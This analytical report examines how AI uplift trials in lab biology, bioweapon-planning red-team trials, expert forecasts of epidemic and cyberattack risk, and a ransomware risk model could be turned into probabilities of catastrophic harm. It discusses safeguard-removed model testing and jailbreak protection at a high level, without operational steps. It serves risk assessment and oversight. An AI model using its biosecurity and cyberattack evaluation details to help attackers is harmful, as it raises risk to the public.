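The main outcome gives no sign that models helped. The groups differed by one person, and the P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

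Other results suggested that the model helped. The model group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and its success rate on that task was higher, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This progress matters because the trial stopped after eight weeks, while an attacker has no fixed deadline. Someone who has got further by week eight may be more likely to finish eventually.

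Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier users did no better on the cell culture task than lighter users. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one.

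### What the interval leaves open

If we take the control group's 6.6% success rate as exact, the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means that models could have lowered the rate to below 2%, raised it to about 17%, or had any effect in between. Active Site had expected many more successes, and planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the control group would complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the forecasters and experts they surveyed expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the control group to do so.

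Both pairs of figures have a ratio slightly above 2, well inside the interval, so the results don't rule out the predicted relative effect. But they are strong evidence against the predicted success rates, because 4 successes among 77 people would be very unlikely if the true rate were 27%.

The low success rates also greatly reduced the trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If models had doubled novices' odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this one would have failed to detect the effect nearly two times in three.

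The team also pooled all five tasks in a single analysis that accounted for the difficulty of each task and the ability of each person. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The interval includes a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, and a doubling, but not a tripling. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little.

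The pooled figure deserves less weight than a planned result would, because the team chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative. It also applies to one typical task, but an attacker would have to complete every stage. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion seems fair if "large" means at least a tripling, but too strong if it means a doubling.

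### Wrong advice from the models

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the main obstacle, better chatbots might not change the result much. Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, but they didn't work out how many failures this explained.

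In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND tried to do so, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) first examines how participants chose their materials and method, which requires no laboratory skill. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so hands-on skill appeared to be the bottleneck.

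But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, and according to their notebooks, they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had chosen both materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

The 41% is an upper estimate of how often novices could do the hands-on part. The people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work, and nobody knows how the others would have done with those materials. Seventeen of the 29 who chose correctly still failed, so skill mattered too, but the reanalysis undermines the idea that it was the only barrier. A wrong answer about materials is the sort of mistake a developer can fix by training a better model.

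Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The size of the increase is hard to predict, because people who get past one step may fail at the next. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models, so a developer can't use it as a limit for a model released in late 2026.

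### Larger effects on a computer

Studies of tasks done on a computer have found much bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with or without models throughout. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

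Four of the problem sets had scores from experts working without models, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so their results don't show the most a skilled user could get from the same models.

A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. Dividing these rounded figures gives 3.4 rather than the published ratio of 4.16, which may be an odds ratio or may include a statistical adjustment.

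Zhang and colleagues' interval starts at 2.63, almost exactly where Active Site's pooled interval ends. Different tasks are a more likely explanation for the gap than different models, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A model can supply the whole answer to a question, but in a laboratory it can only provide advice, and a person has to understand that advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out.

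Writing a plan for an experiment falls somewhere in between. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone. That is close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. But much can go wrong between having instructions and getting a result, as the Active Site participants showed.

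*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the similar example of a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol but may not be able to help someone whose experiment has just failed.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure using bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the model group completed the procedure.

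The model group's success rate on the first attempt was three times the control group's, but only four people succeeded in total. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would be in the model group by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but also reports one success on each attempt, which adds up to two. The control group's success rate could therefore be 40% or 60%. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the rates don't show how either group would have done without hints.

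Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how the model responds than aim for statistical significance. They argue that people vary too much, and that trials will usually be too small, for significance to be a sensible goal, and they don't present the pilot as a measurement of uplift. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Such observations can help explain why a model failed to help, but they can't provide the success rate needed for a numerical risk estimate.

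They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a model can add little if most people succeed without it. But when almost nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes very unstable, and when nobody does, it can't be calculated because that would mean dividing by zero. The Active Site trial had a version of this problem, since one more success in its control group would have changed the main ratio noticeably.

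### Anthropic's planning trials

Some developers also run uplift trials before a release. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and as one reason for the model's stricter safeguards.

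In its April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the total.

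The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

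The mark of 1.8 is useful for tracking progress between models, but it is an odd measure of danger. If every participant made exactly one critical failure, the average would be 1.0, which is notable by Anthropic's standard, yet none of the protocols would work. If one participant in 12 wrote a flawless protocol and the other 11 made five critical failures each, the average would be about 4.6, far above the mark. The second group would be more worrying for a risk estimate, because one person would have a protocol that might work.

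A second Mythos Preview trial used a mark that avoids this problem. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and even one plan would have counted as notable if graders had judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model. They found no such plan. With only ten people, this is weak evidence, because zero successes is compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate as high as 26%.

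For Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic used five teams of three instead of individuals. The teams planned catastrophic scenarios, and every plan still had critical gaps. The signal was stronger in a separate exercise, in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, worked on a defensive problem in plant biology. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three expert pairs on scientific quality and feasibility.

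If that result holds up, a model can replace a lot of specialist knowledge, at least in a paper exercise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. But no group did the exercise without the model, so the time saved is an estimate, not a measurement. With only three pairs on each side, one unusually strong or weak pair could also have changed the result.

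*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's next version, agrees with the company that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that this conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three assessed chemical weapons.

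### Why a ratio is not a risk

Suppose that a trial had measured the ratio perfectly. If N people a year attempt an attack, the number of extra successes that the model causes is

N × p_C × (R − 1).

The ratio R is the only one of these quantities that uplift studies are designed to measure. As an invented example, suppose that ten people a year try and that the model doubles their chance of success, so R is 2. The model adds one success per century if one attempt in a thousand would have succeeded without it, and one per year if one in ten would have. None of the trials was designed to measure how many people each success would harm.

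The control group's 6.6% in the Active Site trial is the rate at which paid volunteers completed three separate exercises in a fully equipped laboratory, so it can't be used as p_C. The volunteers didn't have to find the money, build the laboratory, obtain the materials or avoid the police, which makes 6.6% too high as an estimate for real attackers. But they also had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask an expert for help, which makes it too low for an attacker who might have years and a friend with a biology degree.

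A trial's main result also describes a typical participant, but the people who matter most for a catastrophe are unlikely to be typical. A threshold like California's might depend on the most capable one in a thousand attackers. It is unclear whether models help such people more or less than novices. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least, but chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that people with more expertise got more out of it. If the chemists are right, trials with novices could miss the largest increases in danger.

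Laboratory trials have included few experts. Hong and colleagues note that earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare and either very short or limited to ten people or fewer, and their own trial included only novices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published lessons from one of its researchers who helped run the Active Site trial. The researcher warns that studies of expert teams will be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight, since the results themselves could be dangerous.

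Uplift studies also struggle to measure low success rates. If none of 77 participants had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%. Detecting a model that doubles the success rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, with the usual 80% power, would take more than 20,000 people in each group, and nobody is going to run a laboratory trial that large. For low-probability attacks, an uplift study can show which steps a model makes easier, but estimating the probability of success requires another method.

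### Trials take longer than releases

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. That cost falls between METR's estimates for two sets of biology questions, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The shortage of people who can run a large experiment well is a bigger obstacle than the money.

A developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like Active Site's. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running. The team published its paper in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis of the models' mistakes followed in November. A developer preparing a release that month therefore had good laboratory evidence about models that were more than a year old.

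Planning trials are just short enough to finish before a release. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version of the model because they took too long to repeat on the final one, and relied on automated tests to check that the two versions were similar. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worry that such slow, labour-intensive evaluations could become impractical as models improve faster.

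METR suggests running large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using quicker tests for each release in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predicted what people can do with a model. This works if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, and if a few months of higher risk are tolerable. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back after the trial.

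## Can experts turn test results into a probability of mass deaths?

No experiment can show how many people will try to cause an epidemic in a given year, or how many will succeed, so researchers who want those numbers have to ask people for their judgement. In expert elicitation, experts answer precisely worded questions with probabilities, usually give their reasons, and often revise their answers after seeing other people's. Since 2025, researchers have used this procedure to connect test results with the chance of a disaster.

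### How conditional forecasting works

In a conditional forecast, an expert estimates the yearly chance of a disaster, first as things stand and then supposing that a model has passed a particular test. These estimates are written P(D) and P(D | E), where D is the disaster and E is the test result. Experts make the forecasts in advance, so a developer whose model later passes the test can look up the estimate, which helps when the launch is only days away.

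For any one person, the answers should fit together like this:

P(D) = P(E) × P(D | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(D | not E).

As an invented example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will pass the test. The expert gives the disaster a 1.5% chance if one does and a 0.17% chance if none does, which makes the overall chance about 0.3%. If a model then passes, the expert should raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

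Only part of that increase comes from the model that passed. An expert who learns that a model passed a hard test years early will also infer that AI in general is moving quickly and that rival models will soon pass too. P(D | E) includes the risk from all of this, so it is a reasonable guide to the total danger in a world where E has happened, but it overstates the danger that one developer's model adds.

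### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They asked the same question of 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups then answered again for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, imagining that testers had found it in early 2026.

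The median expert initially put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for superforecasters. Several other capabilities raised the experts' median by about as much. Respondents may have treated each capability as a sign that AI had become dangerous in general, rather than working out how much risk it would add.

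Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the AI-related increase in risk. A developer controls only some of these safeguards, so it can't attribute the whole reduction to its own precautions.

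One of the hypothetical capabilities already existed when the study came out in July 2025. SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 against teams of virologists and found that it matched the top team, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. Taken at face value, the experts' answers now implied a yearly risk of 1.5%.

### What the Active Site results changed

The institute's next biorisk survey asked about the Active Site trial, in which models did little to help novices complete three core laboratory tasks. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Respondents predicted the trial's results and estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage.

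| | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the true success rates, perhaps because people with years of experience forget how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, though, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The virologists were closer on the relative effect of models. The trial found that models did not increase success, whereas the virologists' two medians imply an increase of about a third and the superforecasters' imply a doubling.

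The median respondent put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier study. Yet o3 had since met a condition that those experts had predicted would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the match suggests that conditional forecasts, in which people imagine a test result, may overstate how much the real result changes their views.

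Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents cut their estimates of what novices could achieve in a laboratory by much more, so most of them evidently thought novices' laboratory skill was only a small part of the risk.

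Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with models, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the risk. It makes sense that the risk rose by much less than fivefold, because the question also covered accidental releases, and helping novices has little effect on the chance of an accident at a professional laboratory.

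*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic, counting only those that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza, and if AI can also help write satisfactory attack plans. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

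The sixfold increase and the doubling that Parry and colleagues found are close in absolute terms, at 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points. The ratios differ mainly because Righetti's starting risk leaves out accidents and states. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the estimates assumed different test results and Righetti's reviewers may have been influenced by his figures. The reviewers were also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000 expected deaths per year given the assumed results.

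### Disagreement, and the lack of a score

The medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The hypothetical trial results changed the median by at most about fourfold, so forecasts differed much more between respondents than between trial results.

The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues correctly describe as greater consensus. But respondents had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so their estimates could have converged without becoming more accurate.

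Forecasters normally settle such disagreements by comparing past forecasts with what happened. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days should see rain on about 30 of them. Epidemics that kill 100,000 people are far too rare for this method. Suppose one person estimates the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, and that the risk stays constant. A year without such an epidemic favours the lower estimate by odds of about 1.01 to 1. It would take nearly 250 such years in a row to favour it by 20 to 1.

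One alternative is to rely on people who do well on questions that can be scored. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 respondents who had most accurately predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices. These respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk was somewhat lower, at 0.18%, but they still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

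A larger forecasting tournament supports the same conclusion. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and 38 of the 172 questions have since been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to any one expert's opinion.

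The tournament's participants were especially poor at predicting AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. A later group of forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that many of them thought developers would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. The same group slightly overestimated progress on a programming test, predicting a best score of 88% when the actual best was 81%.

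Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI in biology. They expected it to match the virologists at least five years later than it did, and they overestimated how much models would help novices in 2025. These errors would partly cancel out in a risk estimate, but only by luck, and forecasters may not keep overestimating the help novices get. After seeing the trial's results, respondents predicted that only 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the 2025 models' advice.

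Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. He also says that researchers don't yet know how best to elicit such forecasts.

Experts are also in short supply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants discussed using language models to simulate experts, which would be quick enough before every release. But the workshop's report calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem, and human experts disagree too much to be a reliable substitute for those outcomes. A language model that reproduced the experts' median estimate would also reproduce their mistakes.

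### Forecasts of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to forecast in one respect, because some very expensive ones have already happened. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves, and considered only those that damage data. Since 2009, two such worms, both in 2017, have each caused at least $1 billion in damage, a rate of about 13% a year. Only one, NotPetya, reached about $10 billion.

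In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters estimated the chance of a computer worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026. They then gave a second estimate, assuming a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare, powerful exploits that such a worm needs. The median expert estimate rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster estimate rose from about 5% to 15%. The historical rate, based on one past event, is about 6% a year, so the experts' starting estimate was roughly twice that rate and the superforecasters' was close to it.

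The 41% assumes that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. When Halstead and Righetti published in July 2026, they thought this condition was still unmet, because no version of Claude Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public. So a developer couldn't simply quote the 41% for a model that passed such a test but was kept behind safeguards. The median expert had expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

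Respondents also assigned probabilities to bands of total damage from worms in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI. The median expert gave a 20% chance of between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% chance of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Even a 0.1% chance of losing $3 trillion adds $3 billion a year to expected damage, about three times the historical average for large worms. Halstead and Righetti added up the bands and found the totals implausible, because they were about ten times what would be expected from past damage. People find it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, and expected harm can depend almost entirely on which one they choose.

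Other cyber forecasts are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's annual figures will show how accurate these forecasts were, but those figures combine losses from a huge number of separate frauds and thefts, whereas California's definition requires a single incident.

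Scores for forecasts of single attacks are less informative. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question on disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries. When it closed in 2026, the crowd put the chance at 4%, and no qualifying attack had taken place. That result fits a true chance of 1% or 20% nearly as well as it fits 4%.

### Questions closer to 50 deaths and $1 billion

The death threshold in the epidemic studies is about 2,000 times the one in California's law, so even a very low estimated probability of crossing it doesn't imply a low probability of 51 deaths.

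The May and June survey used the threshold closest to the statutory casualty figure. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 15% to 18% by that date, though this only approximates the median forecast.

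These figures are far higher than those for epidemics, but they describe a different set of events. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often. Many of the accidents would fall outside California's definition. The survey also counted deaths but not serious injuries, and its damage threshold is 100 times California's.

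Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has had questions that use a $1 billion threshold. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In late 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Those are almost exactly the numbers in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. But *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that the question excludes cases in which a person tells the AI to cause the harm, so it leaves out the deliberate attacks that most dangerous-capability tests are about.

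A much larger survey used harm bands that don't match the statutory thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks over the next five years. On average, experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The average also gives more weight to very high answers than a median would, and people asked to divide points among five levels may put some in each.

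On MIT FutureTech's survey scale, 51 deaths is "substantial" harm (1 to 99 casualties), while a $1 billion loss is "severe" ($100 million to $10 billion). California treats the two as equally catastrophic. Because each figure falls in the middle of a band, readers can't work out from the published answers how likely experts think either is to be exceeded.

| Harm | Period | Supposed test result | Estimate |
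|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | AI matches the top virology team | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% |
| Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | 25% of novices succeed with models, 5% without | 0.3%, rising to 0.7% |
| Data-damaging worm, at least $10 billion | 2026 | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop the exploits | Experts about 12%, rising to 41%; superforecasters about 5%, rising to 15% |
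| AI-driven event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion | By the end of 2050 | None | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| AI malfunction, at least 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | None | 80% |

None of these forecasts gives the chance that a particular model that passed a particular test will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Some start from a test result, but they concern harms at least ten times as large as California's figures. Forecasts of harms close to those figures don't start from a test result.

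## Can a model of attack pathways produce a dollar figure?

Any estimate of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks depends on assumptions about how many people will attack, how often and how well they will do it, and how much their victims will lose. Forecasters who estimate the damage directly leave most of these assumptions unstated. With a model of attack pathways, they state the assumptions as separate numbers, adjust them based on test results, and multiply them to estimate the damage.

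SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published the fullest attempt so far in three papers in December 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers model the risks of their systems and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

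### The six steps

The researchers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then break each scenario into factors and estimate those factors for a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. Next, they pick tests whose scores might show how much AI could change each factor. Experts then estimate the change, and a computer simulation combines their estimates.

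For each scenario, the calculation is

yearly damage = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. Keeping the factors apart shows how AI makes things worse. It could bring in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make them better at it, or help them do more damage each time.

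To estimate P, the researchers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts the stages of an attack into 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They keep only the stages at which a failure would ruin the attack. An attacker has to get through all of them, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has completed the one before. An attack with nine stages that each succeed 80% of the time (an invented figure) succeeds only about 13% of the time. The formula treats every stage as a pass or a fail, which leaves out partial successes. A criminal who steals a company's data but fails to lock its computers has still done some harm.

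### Ransomware against small companies

The scenario that SaferAI worked out most thoroughly involves criminal groups of about ten people, with about $1 million in resources. They attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the most likely values give

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

All four inputs are estimates. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They then estimated what share were the right size, attacked companies like these and used the methods in the scenario, which left about ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

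Three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The modelers settled on 200 because they trusted the first calculation most. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, whereas the finished risk model uses 6.4%. Using 6.4% would have raised both figures, so the three calculations agree less well than they seem to.

The damage figure adds $650,000 in recovery costs to an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. Recovery costs make up most of the total, and they may be overestimated because they come from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

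The researchers made a rough check of the result. Their inputs imply that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they think do this work, that comes to about $600 million, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for ransoms worldwide in 2024. The ransom total therefore seems about right, provided that everyone earns roughly the same. But half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total, so the check provides little evidence about the separate factors, which experts must adjust for AI.

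### From a test score to an amount of damage

To account for AI, SaferAI chose two public tests from more than 20. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and used five of them as capability levels. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could do every task up to a given level.

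SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to do this 50 times. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and then revised them. The exercise covered only the small-company ransomware scenario, cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

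As with the conditional forecasts, a developer could look up a new model's scores later without consulting the experts again, because their answers cover capabilities that no model had at the time.

The simulation turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution for each factor. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Each round uses a single expert because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about others, and mixing experts would hide that.

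For factors with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted range is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest values allowed. A higher b raises the average even if m doesn't change, so an expert's view of the extreme case can matter as much as the best guess.

The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets. The estimates with AI come from simulated experts, which are language models playing the role of human experts. "Saturated" means AI can reliably do all the tasks in both tests.

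| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Yearly damage | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

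The first column, the baseline, isn't comparable with the others, so the table doesn't show that late-2025 AI adds only $1 million a year or makes attackers less successful. The baseline's $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million for late-2025 AI is the most common result of a simulation. That result can be much lower than the product of most likely values, because the ranges for several stages of the attack extend much further down than up, and one low draw lowers the whole product. Multiplying the most likely late-2025 values for the stages, as in the baseline calculation, would give a success rate of about 11% instead of 1.6%.

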